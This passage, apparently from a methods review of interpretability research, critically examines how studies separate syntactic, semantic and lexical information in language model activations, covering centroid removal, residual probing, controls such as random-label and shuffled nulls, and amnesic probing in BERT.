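Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, averaged GPT-2's activations over sentences with similar syntax to isolate syntactic information. They parsed every sentence in transcripts of spoken stories, then replaced each word with a random word that had the same part of speech and grammatical role, such as a singular noun that is the subject. They ran an automatic grammar corrector on up to 1,000 variants of each sentence, discarded those whose length or parts of speech had changed, and kept the ten whose syntax trees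 were most similar to the original's. For "not very happy", one variant was "dimly so true". They averaged the ten variants' activations, leaving out the original's, and used the result as the original's syntactic component.

Their taxonomy crosses two distinctions. Lexical information is the same in every context, while compositional information arises only when words combine. Syntactic information concerns structure regardless of meaning, and semantic information is everything else.

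| | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | part of speech | meanings of the single words |
| Compositional | the syntax tree | combined meaning, such as "not very happy" ≈ "sad" |

The researchers acknowledge that defining semantics as a remainder is coarse, because emotional value and style then count as semantic too. They build the variants by random replacement, which mostly yields nonsense, so after subtracting the average, the remainder also includes whatever distinguishes a sensible sentence from a nonsensical one, probably including how predictable its words are.

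To check that ten variants were enough, Caucheteux and colleagues measured the cosine between the average of $k$ variants and the average of $k-1$, and found that it levelled off at about eight variants. But two averages that share almost all their sentences will be similar even if content has not averaged out. Suppose that content contributes nine times as much variance to a single activation as structure does. In an average of ten sentences, content still accounts for 47% of the variance, yet the averages of nine and ten sentences have a cosine of about 0.97. Two averages of ten different sentences each would have a cosine of only 0.53, so comparing those would be a stricter test.

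The leftover content comes from the variants, so it makes the syntactic component noisier without revealing what the original sentence means. A decoding test supports this. Caucheteux and colleagues built syntactic components for 100 Wikipedia sentences, about 2,800 words in total, and trained linear decoders on them. The decoders could predict a word's part of speech and its depth in the syntax tree, but not its frequency, static word vector or semantic category. Decoders trained on the full activations could predict all five. The researchers tested only the averages, so they would not have detected any syntax left in the remainder.

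They then used the components to predict brain scans of 345 people listening to the stories and concluded that syntax and semantics share a widespread network instead of occupying separate regions.

### Removing centroids from DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo and colleagues built centroids for both structure and meaning, and measured how removing each one affects the other. Their main model is DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

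Language models wrote 2,098 English sentences of 6 to 10 words, following 96 part-of-speech templates with at least five sentences each. Every sentence has a "syntax twin" with the same template and an unrelated meaning, and roughly 1,600 also have a paraphrase with a different structure. A sentence's structure centroid is the average of its twins' activations. Its meaning centroid is the average of the activations for its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. Using six languages instead of four made no significant difference, so adding more would probably not help much.

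To remove a centroid $S$ from a sentence's activation $X$, the researchers set the component of $X$ along $S$ to zero, as INLP does with a probe's weight vector. If $X = (3, 4)$ and $S = (2, 0)$, this gives $(0, 4)$. Subtracting $S$ would give $(1, 4)$, which still has a component along $S$. Subtraction can also make two sentences' activations more similar, because if neither has a component along $S$, subtracting $S$ gives both the same component, $-S$. Acevedo and colleagues observed this effect when they subtracted the activations of Spanish translations from those of paraphrase pairs.

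They don't measure similarity by comparing the two sentences of a pair directly. For each original sentence, they find its nearest neighbour among the other originals. They then rank all the twins by their distance from the first sentence's twin and look up the rank of the neighbour's twin. After doing the same in the other direction, they compute

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{2\bar r}{N}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average rank and $N$ the number of sentences. The result is close to 1 if nearest neighbours always correspond and 0 if the two sets are unrelated. With about 2,000 sentences, a similarity of 0.7 means that the neighbour's twin ranks around 300th on average. Before computing distances, they clip extreme activation values, which should limit the influence of massive activations.

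The structural similarity between originals and twins was above 0.7 at every layer when each sentence was represented by the concatenated activations of its last tokens. Averaging over the tokens, which discards their order, lowered the similarity, but it stayed above 0.4. The high values in the first layers probably reflect word classes more than any structure the model has built, because twins have words of the same class, such as determiners or past-tense verbs, in the same positions. The similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, then fell again at the very end.

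Removing the matching structure centroid greatly reduced structural similarity, and removing the matching meaning centroid greatly reduced the similarity of paraphrases, especially in the central layers. As a control, the researchers instead removed the centroid of a randomly chosen template or sentence. This mostly reduced similarity less, so the matching centroids contain information specific to the sentence.

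The main finding is that removing meaning centroids left structural similarity largely intact, while removing structure centroids clearly reduced the similarity of paraphrases in the central layers. Removing randomly chosen meaning centroids had about the same small effect on structural similarity. In the central layers, removing structure centroids reduced paraphrase similarity more than removing random structure centroids did, but less than removing meaning centroids did. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, showed the same asymmetry.

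After the average activation is subtracted, the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of an activation's squared length in the central layers. That is a lot for two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it leaves most of the activation unexplained. The two centroids are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.1. In published training snapshots of Pythia-6.9b, the structure centroids' share reached roughly half very early and later declined, while the meaning centroids' share grew gradually.

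### How well the centroids match their names

A part-of-speech template is only a proxy for structure. Acevedo and colleagues point out that "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same template as "I liked the twist in the plot", although the final phrase belongs to the verb in the first sentence and to the noun "twist" in the second. They inspected examples of every template and found that sentences sharing a template mostly shared a structure. The templates are also finer than structure in some respects, because the tags distinguish singular from plural nouns and past from present tense. A structure centroid can therefore contain information about tense, which Jawahar and colleagues counted as semantic.

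Translations share more than the meaning of the whole sentence. The researchers asked for "plain and faithful" translations into most of the languages, and "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas" follows its English original almost word for word, so some structure could survive the averaging. More importantly, every translation contains a word for "rules" and a word for "observe", so a meaning centroid might be little more than a collection of word meanings. If so, "The lawyer questioned the witness" and "The witness questioned the lawyer" would have nearly the same centroid. The paraphrase test wouldn't detect this, because its sentences are on many different subjects and matching the main words is often enough to find the right one. Adding sentences with exchanged roles to the test would reveal the problem.

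The procedure also removes only one direction from each sentence. If the activation is exactly the centroid plus unrelated content, as in the simple model above, one direction is enough. But suppose the structural part of a sentence is (1.5, 0.5) and the centroid is (1, 1). The projection removes (1, 1) and leaves (0.5, −0.5), which has a fifth of the original squared length. Differences within a template, such as the one between the spoon and the plot, remain because the centroid contains only their average. LEACE, by comparison, could remove up to 95 dimensions to make the averages of 96 templates equal.

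As a control, Acevedo and colleagues also removed a randomly chosen structure centroid. For concatenated tokens, this had a strong effect in the middle layers, which they leave to future work to explain. The reason may be that templates share much of their structure. If two centroids have a cosine of 0.8, removing one also removes 64% of the other's squared length.

The difference could also arise because all the centroids contain the average activation of all sentences. The researchers describe subtracting this average when they compute the centroids' share of the squared length and when they train probes, but not when they compute the similarity curves. In the probing experiment, random structure centroids did little harm. Repeating the similarity measurements after subtracting the average would show whether the average explains the difference.

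### What the asymmetry could mean

Acevedo and colleagues suggest that a sentence keeps its syntactic structure when its meaning is removed, but that removing its syntax also removes information that matters for meaning, such as whether a noun comes before or after the verb. They consider this compatible with the view that syntax is autonomous, and speculate that this autonomy could be a universal property of linguistic representations.

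Their probes agree with only half of this picture. One probe had to identify a sentence's template. A second test looked for its paraphrase among all the paraphrases and counted a success if the right one was among the three with the highest cosine. The table gives the success rate at the best layer:

| Model | Template, intact | Template, meaning removed | Template, structure removed | Paraphrase, intact | Paraphrase, meaning removed | Paraphrase, structure removed |
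|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-7b | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Gemma3-12b | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

Removing meaning doesn't affect the template probe at all, as we would expect from the similarity curves. But removing structure makes paraphrases easier to find in all three models. Since a sentence and its paraphrase have different structures, structure is a distraction in this task. This result conflicts with the similarity curves, perhaps partly because the scores are only for the best layer, which can hide damage in other layers. The scores also come from single runs, so the one-point increase in Qwen2-7b could be noise. Still, whether removing structure harms meaning seems to depend on how one measures meaning.

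The near-zero template scores don't prove that the information is gone, either, because the researchers trained the probe on intact twins and applied it to the altered originals. A new probe trained on altered sentences might do better. The researchers also had to know each sentence's template to remove the right centroid, and removing it leaves the activation exactly perpendicular to that centroid. Someone with all 96 centroids could therefore identify the template by checking which one is perpendicular to the activation. Subtracting a known label can cause the same kind of leak.

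The two halves of the asymmetry also come from different set-ups. The researchers tested how removing meaning affects structure on concatenated tokens, where structure is most visible, and how removing structure affects meaning on averaged tokens, where meaning is most visible. Meaning centroids account for less of the activation when tokens are concatenated, perhaps because the last three tokens of a German sentence rarely correspond to those of its Spanish translation. Removing the centroids may therefore spare structure partly because this removes less. Only the original sentences have translations, so each twin loses the direction of its partner's meaning, which has little to do with the twin, and keeps its own.

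This can't explain why removing structure lowers the similarity of paraphrases, since structure centroids are also weaker in the set-up where the researchers observed that effect. A simpler explanation is that the structure centroids contain some meaning, such as the "could or should" shared by the sentences about rules, items and tasks. Translation into six languages may remove structure more thoroughly than changing the words within a template removes meaning. The asymmetry would then come from how pure the centroids are and would not be evidence of how the model organises language. Measuring all four combinations of centroid and similarity on both kinds of token representation would remove the ambiguity about token representation. Building structure centroids from nonsense sentences, as Caucheteux and colleagues did, would help keep meaning out of them.

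### A synthetic case with known factors

Nobody has a true list of the parts of real language to compare the centroids with, so Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on artificial data. At every step, five hidden processes, which they call factors, each emit a symbol. Three factors have three possible symbols and two have four, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, each of which is one token. The transformers receive only the token numbers, with no indication that the tokens have parts.

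To predict the next token, the model must track the state of each factor, which takes two numbers per factor. Representing the five factors separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, whereas representing every combination of states jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, 11 dimensions were enough to explain 95% of the variance in the activations. Larger models, which had room for all 242 dimensions, also tended to represent the factors separately.

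To find each factor's subspace, the researchers used the same logic as centroids. They held the symbols of four factors fixed, varied the fifth, and subtracted the average activation. The four fixed factors contribute the same amount to every activation in the set, so the remaining differences must come from the fifth. The researchers repeated this for many settings of the fixed factors and looked for the main directions of variation.

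The subspaces were approximately orthogonal. The five factors need 14 dimensions in total when counted separately, and the combined data needs 12, so the subspaces overlap slightly. These counts alone can't establish orthogonality, because two lines ten degrees apart also span two dimensions. But a direct measure of overlap, based on the angles between subspaces, also fell sharply during training for the two main directions of each factor.

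Factors can influence one another and still be represented separately without loss if they are conditionally independent given the tokens so far. Once those tokens are known, learning the state of one factor gives no further information about the others. The models also learned separate representations for a chain of factors that met this condition.

Shai and colleagues broke the condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. Separate representations then lose information that would improve predictions, but the models still adopted them early in training. The models largely kept these representations when up to 5% of tokens were random, and gradually added dimensions when 10% or more were.

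Natural language also violates the condition. After "I saw her duck", a reader may not know whether "duck" is a noun or a verb, or whether it refers to a bird or a movement. Answering one question answers the other. A model that represented the two uncertainties separately would have to assign some probability to "duck" being a noun that means a movement. To avoid this, it would need extra dimensions for the combination of structure and meaning, and averaging over either structure or meaning would not isolate those dimensions.

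## Testing what the separated parts contain

The residual embeddings are nearly perpendicular, but perpendicular vectors can contain the same information. Training new probes on each embedding tests the separation more directly. If an embedding is purely syntactic, probes trained on it should predict syntactic properties and fail on all others. Failure is harder to interpret, because a probe can score poorly for reasons unrelated to the subtraction.

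### Three residuals, three tasks

He and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the syntactic, meaning and reasoning embeddings, with the same minimal pairs they had used to select the layers. Each embedding did best on the task it is named after, with about the same accuracy as the unmodified activations. Accuracy on the other tasks was lower:

| Probe input | Syntax task (BLiMP) | Meaning task (COMPS-BASE) |
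|---|---|---|
| Syntactic embedding | about as before subtraction | 0.589 |
| Meaning embedding | down 33.8% | about as before subtraction |
| Reasoning embedding | down 36.8% | 0.605 (down 19.4%) |
| Bag of words | at most 0.6 on each task | 0.665 |

The researchers concede that some scores on mismatched tasks remain "non-trivial", particularly for meaning and reasoning.

The reported decreases could be relative or in percentage points. Under either reading, accuracy on the syntax task fell to no more than 66.2% on the meaning embedding and 63.2% on the reasoning embedding, because it can't have started above 100%. For the meaning task, a final accuracy of 60.5% implies a starting accuracy of about 75% if the decrease is relative and 80% if it is in points.

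The good scores on matching tasks were close to inevitable. The probes use the last token's activation, and the printed examples all end in a full stop. If the researchers kept the full stops, the last token has the same layer-0 activation in every sentence, so the regression predicts the same layer-6 activation for every sentence. Subtracting that constant vector can't change how well a linear probe separates the sentences, so the syntactic embedding would score exactly the same as layer 6. Even without full stops, two sentences that end in the same word have the same vector subtracted, which leaves the difference between their layer-6 activations unchanged.

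The paper describes layer 6 as a layer where syntax probes have levelled off but meaning probes still do badly. A regression from layer 6 therefore has little linearly readable meaning to remove from layer 20. The syntactic embedding also scores low on the meaning task because layer 6 itself scored low.

The three percentage decreases are better evidence because, in each case, a linear probe could decode the earlier property from the later layer before the subtraction and did much worse afterwards. For violations of the rules in 29 BLiMP tasks, the method seems to work roughly as intended.

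But the same tasks were used to choose the layers. Layer 6 was chosen because BLiMP violations are easy to read there, so a regression from layer 6 is unusually likely to remove them from layer 20. Other syntactic information may become readable only between the two layers, and it would then stay in the meaning embedding. To check this, researchers could choose the layers using half of the BLiMP tasks and test the embeddings on the other half, or on different properties such as the depth of the syntax tree. For reasoning, they could use ProntoQA and WinoGrande as new tests of the embedding itself.

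In the re-probing, He and colleagues left out the lexical embedding because they had extracted it directly instead of computing it as a residual. None of the three tasks requires a probe to identify the words in a sentence, so the re-probing doesn't directly test whether the later embeddings still contain word identity, which the first regression was meant to remove. One of the ten tasks that Jawahar and colleagues used with BERT would be suitable, since the probe must tell which of 1,000 words a sentence contains.

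### What words alone can achieve

The bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, reached an accuracy of 0.665 on COMPS-BASE. If it adds up one weight per word, it can't represent the combination of "oven" and "heat", but it can learn that some nouns occur more often in correct sentences than in incorrect ones.

He et al. kept COMPS-BASE, although the 0.6 threshold they applied to BLiMP would have excluded it. Before the subtraction, meaning probes seem to have beaten chance by 25 to 30 points. The classifier achieves 16.5 of those points without access to word order.

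The researchers compare the other embeddings' scores on the meaning task, 0.589 and 0.605, with the 0.665. Because both are lower, they conclude that the subtraction removed spurious lexical and structural information. This conclusion is doubtful because complete removal would give 0.5, and the two embeddings retain 54% and 64% of the classifier's advantage over chance. Sampling error is unlikely to explain scores this far above 0.5, since COMPS-BASE has 49,340 pairs and even 5,000 independent test sentences would give a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points.

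The score of 0.605 counts against the separation whether the probe uses word identity or knowledge about ovens. In the first case the reasoning embedding contains lexical information, and in the second it contains meaning. A score below the classifier's doesn't show that the subtraction removed anything, because one token's activation may never have contained all the words in a form that a linear probe can read. The right comparison is with the same layer's score before the subtraction. For the syntactic embedding, the difference may be exactly zero, if the full stops make its score equal to layer 6's.

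The reasoning task is better protected against such shortcuts. Both versions of a wug example contain the same two opening sentences and differ only in whether the conclusion is about the wug or the dax. Some of the smallest Qwen models score at or near chance on this task, which suggests that simple word cues don't help.

A bag of words is also a weak measure of lexical information because, unlike static embeddings, it can't transfer what it learns about one word to a similar one. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) re-examines sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", which other researchers had written to test whether language models represent pain. An independent review had found that keyword counts and similar surface features separate pain from control sentences with an AUROC of at most 0.73. Barenholtz averaged each sentence's static word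 vectors and reached 0.85 to 0.88, compared with published values of 0.91 to 1.00 for the activations of 25 language models. If COMPS-BASE behaves similarly, 0.665 underestimates what vocabulary alone can achieve. He et al. (2024) had already used averaged static vectors to exclude easy tasks.

Static vectors do surprisingly well on tests of syntax. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, averaged the static GloVe embeddings of the words in each sentence and trained small neural networks on the ten tasks from the BERT study by Jawahar and colleagues. The average contains no information about word order, yet the AUROC was 0.95 for the top-level phrases of a sentence, 0.81 for the number of its subject and 0.78 for the depth of its syntax tree. It was close to chance (0.5) only for swapped clauses (0.55), replaced nouns or verbs (0.53) and swapped neighbouring words (0.50). A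 probe that finds the top-level phrases in a "syntactic" embedding may therefore be relying on vocabulary. Tasks that depend on word order are more convincing, and the BLiMP filter at least moves the evaluation towards them.

### How much the probe contributes

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. Li and Subramani checked for this with random labels, a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Each word has the same random label wherever it occurs, so a probe can only succeed by memorising the labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. If one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels, and another scores 95% and 70%, the second is less accurate but provides better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech.

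Selectivity guards against memorisation, but it doesn't show which property of the activations a successful probe uses. It can also be low for a layer that represents parts of speech perfectly, because random labels are easy to learn when word identity is easy to decode from the activations. This makes layers harder to compare, but the same effect can be used to test a decomposition. One could assign random labels to the nouns in COMPS-BASE, train a probe on the reasoning embedding to predict the label of each sentence's noun, and test it on sentences that combine the same nouns with other properties. If the probe succeeds, the embedding still encodes the noun's identity.

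Accuracy ignores how much training a probe needs. Voita and Titov proposed in 2020 to measure this as a description length, the number of bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits a first batch of labels without any compression. Both sides train the same probe on it and use its predictions to compress the next batch, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

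$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\big(y_{t_i+1}, \dots, y_{t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1}, \dots, h_{t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ the number of batches, $t_i$ the number of labels sent by the end of batch $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that a probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples assigns to the labels in the next batch.

Suppose two probes each predict 1,000 yes-or-no labels, using different embeddings. The first stays at chance for 100 examples and then reaches 90% accuracy, while the second stays at chance for 800 before reaching the same accuracy. Encoding a label takes one bit at chance and about 0.47 bits at 90% accuracy, if the probe's confidence is accurate. The description length is therefore about 522 bits for the first embedding and 894 for the second. Description length would usefully supplement the finding that each residual embedding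 keeps its accuracy on its own task, because a property that was easy to read before the subtraction may be much harder to read afterwards without much change in final accuracy.

Klubička and Kelleher used two simpler baselines, random predictions and probes trained on random vectors. The second measures how well a probe can score just by learning which labels are common. They trained and tested every probe 50 times and treated two average scores as different only if their 99% confidence intervals did not overlap. Without such repetition, a difference of one or two points could be due to chance.

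Their main experiment separated a vector's direction from its length. They replaced each GloVe sentence vector with a random one of the same length, so that only the length information remained. The AUROC was still 0.55 for the number of words in the sentence and 0.53 for top-level phrases, both clearly above the random baselines. When they randomised the lengths too, the scores fell to chance. In BERT, they found that vector length carries information about words that don't fit their context. The GloVe effects are small, but cosines ignore length, so residual embeddings could still share information through their lengths despite the near-zero cosines between them.

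Another control is to probe a model with random weights. An untrained transformer still passes on its token embeddings and mixes in other positions through attention, so a probe can learn a fair amount from it about words and their neighbours. If a probe does no better on the trained model, training can't explain the probe's success.

The control for a residual decomposition should repeat the whole procedure on the untrained model, including the choice of layers. The saturation rule always returns a layer, so it would still return three, and each regression would still leave a residual. These residuals might well be close to perpendicular too. Only re-probing them could then distinguish linguistic structure from something any deep network produces.

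### What an activation adds to a baseline

Comparing two separate scores can hide information that one representation adds to another. Suppose that two probes, one trained on static embeddings and the other on layer 20, each identify parts of speech with 80% accuracy. If they make different mistakes, a probe trained on both representations might reach 95%, which would mean that layer 20 adds a lot of information that the static embeddings lack.

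Hewitt and colleagues introduced conditional probing in 2021 to measure this contribution. They train one probe on the baseline $B$ and the activation $H$ together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activation:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}([B; H]) - \text{score}([B; 0])$$

One study that used static embeddings as the baseline found that part-of-speech information is accessible at deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested. Ordinary probes favour the first layers because they count information already available from the word itself.

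Conditional probing can replace the subtraction when the only question is what a later layer adds. The reasoning embedding is layer 30 minus a linear function of layer 20, so a linear probe given layer 20 and the reasoning embedding can reconstruct layer 30. It therefore has the same information as a probe given layers 20 and 30. If these two layers together predict the correct conclusion better than layer 20 alone, layer 30 has made new information linearly readable. The subtraction is still useful for other purposes, such as predicting brain recordings from one part at a time.

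### Can a layer contain more than its input?

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues raised an objection to the idea that information appears at some layer. Each layer computes its output from the previous one and receives nothing else. For any property $Y$ of a sentence, taking all token positions together,

$$I(Y; H^{(30)}) \le I(Y; H^{(20)}) \le I(Y; H^{(6)}) \le I(Y; \text{text})$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality. Processing can lose information but can't create it, so the plain text already contains everything about a sentence's syntax and meaning that any layer does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to measure information should use the most powerful probe they can find, since a weaker one only underestimates it.

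The inequality applies to all positions together. The last token's activation can still gain information with depth, because attention brings it in from other tokens. But the reasoning embeddings of a whole text can't contain information that its layer-20 activations lack, and no other part of the decomposition can contain information that the layers before it lack.

The usual reply is that people who probe a model want to know which information it has made easy to read. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. If we fix a family of readers, such as linear probes, we can define usable information as how much access to the activation improves the best prediction a reader in this family can make. Decrypting the letter increases usable information without violating the inequality. Conditional probing measures usable information,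 and description length accounts for how many examples a reader needs.

This reply defends layer-by-layer probing, but it limits what the names of the parts can mean. "Reasoning" information becomes whatever a linear probe can read at layer 30 but not at layer 20. A small neural network used as the probe might already read some of it at layer 20, which would move the boundary between meaning and reasoning.

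### Syntax without familiar meanings

Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced a syntactic probe that predicts how many steps apart any two words are in a sentence's syntax tree, in order to reconstruct the tree. Words that are close in the syntax tree are often related in meaning too, so a probe may rely on meaning instead of syntax. *Banana exporting casino imprisoned neutron semantically boggling syntactic probes* gives the example of "green tree". A probe may link the two words because trees are often green, without detecting that an adjective modifies a noun. A layer that represents syntax should link "consular" and "tree" in the same way as "green" and "tree".

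Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested whether syntactic probes rely only on syntax. They trained the probes on ordinary text and applied them to sentences that kept their grammatical structure but contained made-up words, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The probes did worse on these sentences with every model, though in most cases they still beat simple baselines. Some, but probably not all, of what looked like syntax was therefore information about which words go together.

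The drop may also occur because a tokenizer cuts made-up words into unusual pieces, and the model itself may parse such sentences less well, in which case even a perfect probe would do worse. Using real words avoids the unusual tokenization. In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) replaced words with others of the same part of speech and measured the largest drop in a probe's performance for a given number of replacements. They compared BERT and RoBERTa with two kinds of static embeddings on six collections of English text. On some tests the static embeddings were competitive with BERT, and they were about as sensitive to the replacements.

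BLiMP offers some protection because templates generate its sentences, which can describe unlikely events such as a casserole disgusting someone. He and colleagues fit the regressions and predict brain activity using podcast transcripts, which have no such protection. A stricter test of the syntactic embedding would replace the content words in the transcripts with others of the same class and compare the embeddings before and after. If the embedding of "slept" in "The bear slept" mostly reflects structure, it should change little when "bear" becomes "lawyer".

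### Removing static embeddings from Llama

The best example of a controlled subtraction comes from geography. Linear probes can predict a place's location from a language model's activation for its name, and some researchers regard this as evidence of an internal map. Barenholtz tested a simpler explanation, that names from the same region occur with similar words. The test used Gurnee and Tegmark's published data, which give the coordinates of 39,585 places and the death years of 37,539 historical figures. Averaged static vectors explained 47% to 59% of the variance in coordinates, compared with 88% for Llama-2-7B's activations.

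To find out what the two representations share, Barenholtz predicted Llama's activations from the static vectors by ridge regression, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on the residual. This resembles the step that produces the syntactic embedding, with separately trained word vectors in place of layer 0. The explained variance of the probes fell sharply:

| Target | Model | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
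|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude, longitude | Llama-2-7B | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Latitude, longitude | Pythia-2.8B | 0.76, 0.79 | 0.20–0.29 |
| Year of death | Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.29–0.33 |
| Year of death | Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 0.21–0.25 |

The ranges come from different sets of static vectors. In every case, the subtraction removed a third or less of the variance in the activations.

A probe might get worse after any large subtraction, so Barenholtz added two nulls, which are versions of the procedure that should have no effect if the explanation is right. To test whether the size of the removal explains the result, the variance-matched null removes randomly chosen directions until the activations have lost the same share of their variance. To test whether the fitting procedure causes the damage, the shuffled null repeats the regression with the static vectors assigned to the wrong names.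 Both left the probes' performance almost unchanged.

The first null is stricter than it may seem. On average, $k$ random directions in a $d$-dimensional space contain $k/d$ of the variance, so removing a third of the variance from Llama's 4,096 dimensions takes about 1,370 random directions. The prediction from the static vectors spans at most 300. The random removal therefore deletes more than four times as many directions and still does almost no harm.

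Even so, the two representations might share only something coarse, such as the country. Barenholtz checked this by removing everything that a linear regression could predict from each place's country. This removed a fifth to a quarter of the variance, and the explained variance of the coordinate probes fell to 0.01 or less. For historical figures, removing the century took out under 4% of the variance but again eliminated nearly all of the probe performance, so subtracting a small share of the variance can evidently remove most of the information a probe relies on.

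A new probe could still put the places within a country in roughly the right order. In Llama, the correlation between its predictions and true latitude was 0.55 after country was removed. Removing the rest of the static information lowered it to 0.46, while removing random directions with the same variance lowered it only to 0.54. So the static vectors and the activations mostly share country membership, along with part of the arrangement of places within each country.

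Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack a model of the world. The separation is linear, and the largest model tested is Llama-2-7B. Averaged word vectors ignore word order, so they probably understate what word associations can achieve. The experiments also don't test whether the model uses the information the probes decode.

### The same nulls for syntax and meaning

Both nulls would be easy to add to a linguistic decomposition. For example, the variance-matched null could be used to check the 33.8% decrease in syntax accuracy on the meaning embedding. This would mean removing random directions from layer 20 instead of the prediction from layer 6, then repeating the syntax probe. If accuracy fell by a similar amount, the original decrease would reflect the size of the subtraction and would not show that layer 6 supplied the syntax.

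Massive activations complicate this version. Suppose layer 6 explains 99% of the variance in layer 20 because a few extreme values dominate both. A matched removal would then have to delete about 99% of the directions, or roughly 5,070 of 5,120, and almost any probe would fail. It would make more sense to match the variance that remains after excluding the extreme tokens and the dominant component.

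The shuffled null would pair each token's layer-20 activation with the layer-6 activation of another token chosen at random before fitting the regression. With 5,120 predictors and 160,000 tokens, an unpenalised regression would fit about 3% of the variance by chance, so the subtraction should change the activations little. If syntax accuracy still fell, something would be wrong with the procedure.

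Language also allows more informative ways of shuffling. One could exchange layer-6 activations only between occurrences of the same word, such as "bear" in one episode and "bear" in another, which preserves word identity but breaks the link with the particular sentence. If subtracting the resulting prediction reduced syntax accuracy as much as the real subtraction does, layer 6's contribution would be mostly lexical. Exchanging activations between different words in the same position of sentences with the same template would preserve much of the structure while changing the words.

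Barenholtz also held out whole groups. When names are split randomly into training and test sets, Llama explains 89% of the variance in both latitude and longitude. When the test names all come from a continent missing from the training data, the explained variance drops to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and no other representation in the comparison does well either. One could run a similar test for syntax by training a single probe on violations of subject-verb agreement and testing it on sentences where "himself" refers to the wrong noun. If the probe worked on the syntactic embedding, the embedding would contain something that different grammatical errors have in common. If it failed, good scores on 29 tasks could come from 29 unrelated signals that are all readable by layer 6.

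## Intervening on the model to test whether it uses the parts

To find out whether a model uses a component that a probe can read, researchers intervene on the component in one of two ways. In a removal experiment, they erase a property and check whether the model gets worse. In a replacement experiment, they change the property's value, often to one taken from a different sentence, and check whether the output changes as predicted. If a component stores the subject's number, for example, changing singular to plural should turn "is" into "are". Replacement is the more demanding test because almost any damage can make a model worse, but random damage is unlikely to produce "are" only where a plural subject would require it.

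### Removing grammatical information from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran removal experiments on BERT. They took activations from the last layer, removed one of six labelled properties with INLP (the repeated projection described earlier), and passed the result to the step that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. BERT started with an accuracy of 94%, because in this version of the experiment it could see the word it had to predict. The table gives the results in per cent:

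| Property | Probe accuracy | Share of the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
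| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing 585 random directions, so BERT seems to depend on that information, or on something that INLP removes with it. Probes could detect phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing the boundary information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's high accuracy on a property doesn't show that the model uses that property.

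They also report that probe accuracy and importance are uncorrelated across the six properties (p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than the phrase boundaries. The table gives a rank correlation of −0.09, but with only six properties, it would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The result also depends on how we measure readability. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats always guessing the most common label, the correlation rises to 0.77. Finally, ranking the properties by importance gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, so the size of the removal could explain their importance.

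Even there, BERT may have used the boundaries before the last layer. In another version of the experiment, the researchers hid the word and removed each property from one layer at a time. Phrase ends mattered most at layer 6 and phrase starts at layers 5 and 7, although the effect for phrase starts was small.

In this version, removing coarse part of speech from the last layer lowered BERT's accuracy from 57% to 33%, while random removal lowered it only to 55%. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. We would expect these errors if BERT could no longer predict which class of word comes next.

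The layers where removing a property matters most aren't always those where probes are most accurate. With the word visible, probes identified coarse part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it had the largest effect at layer 11, where it reduced performance by 41 points. By contrast, Tenney et al.'s pipeline places parts of speech early. With the word hidden, removal mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, while probes became accurate only in the last layers. He et al. choose their layers by probe accuracy alone, so they may have missed the layers where removing a property would affect the model most.

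A removal experiment can also miss a property that the model uses, because later layers can rebuild it. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, again with the word visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

### More precise removal

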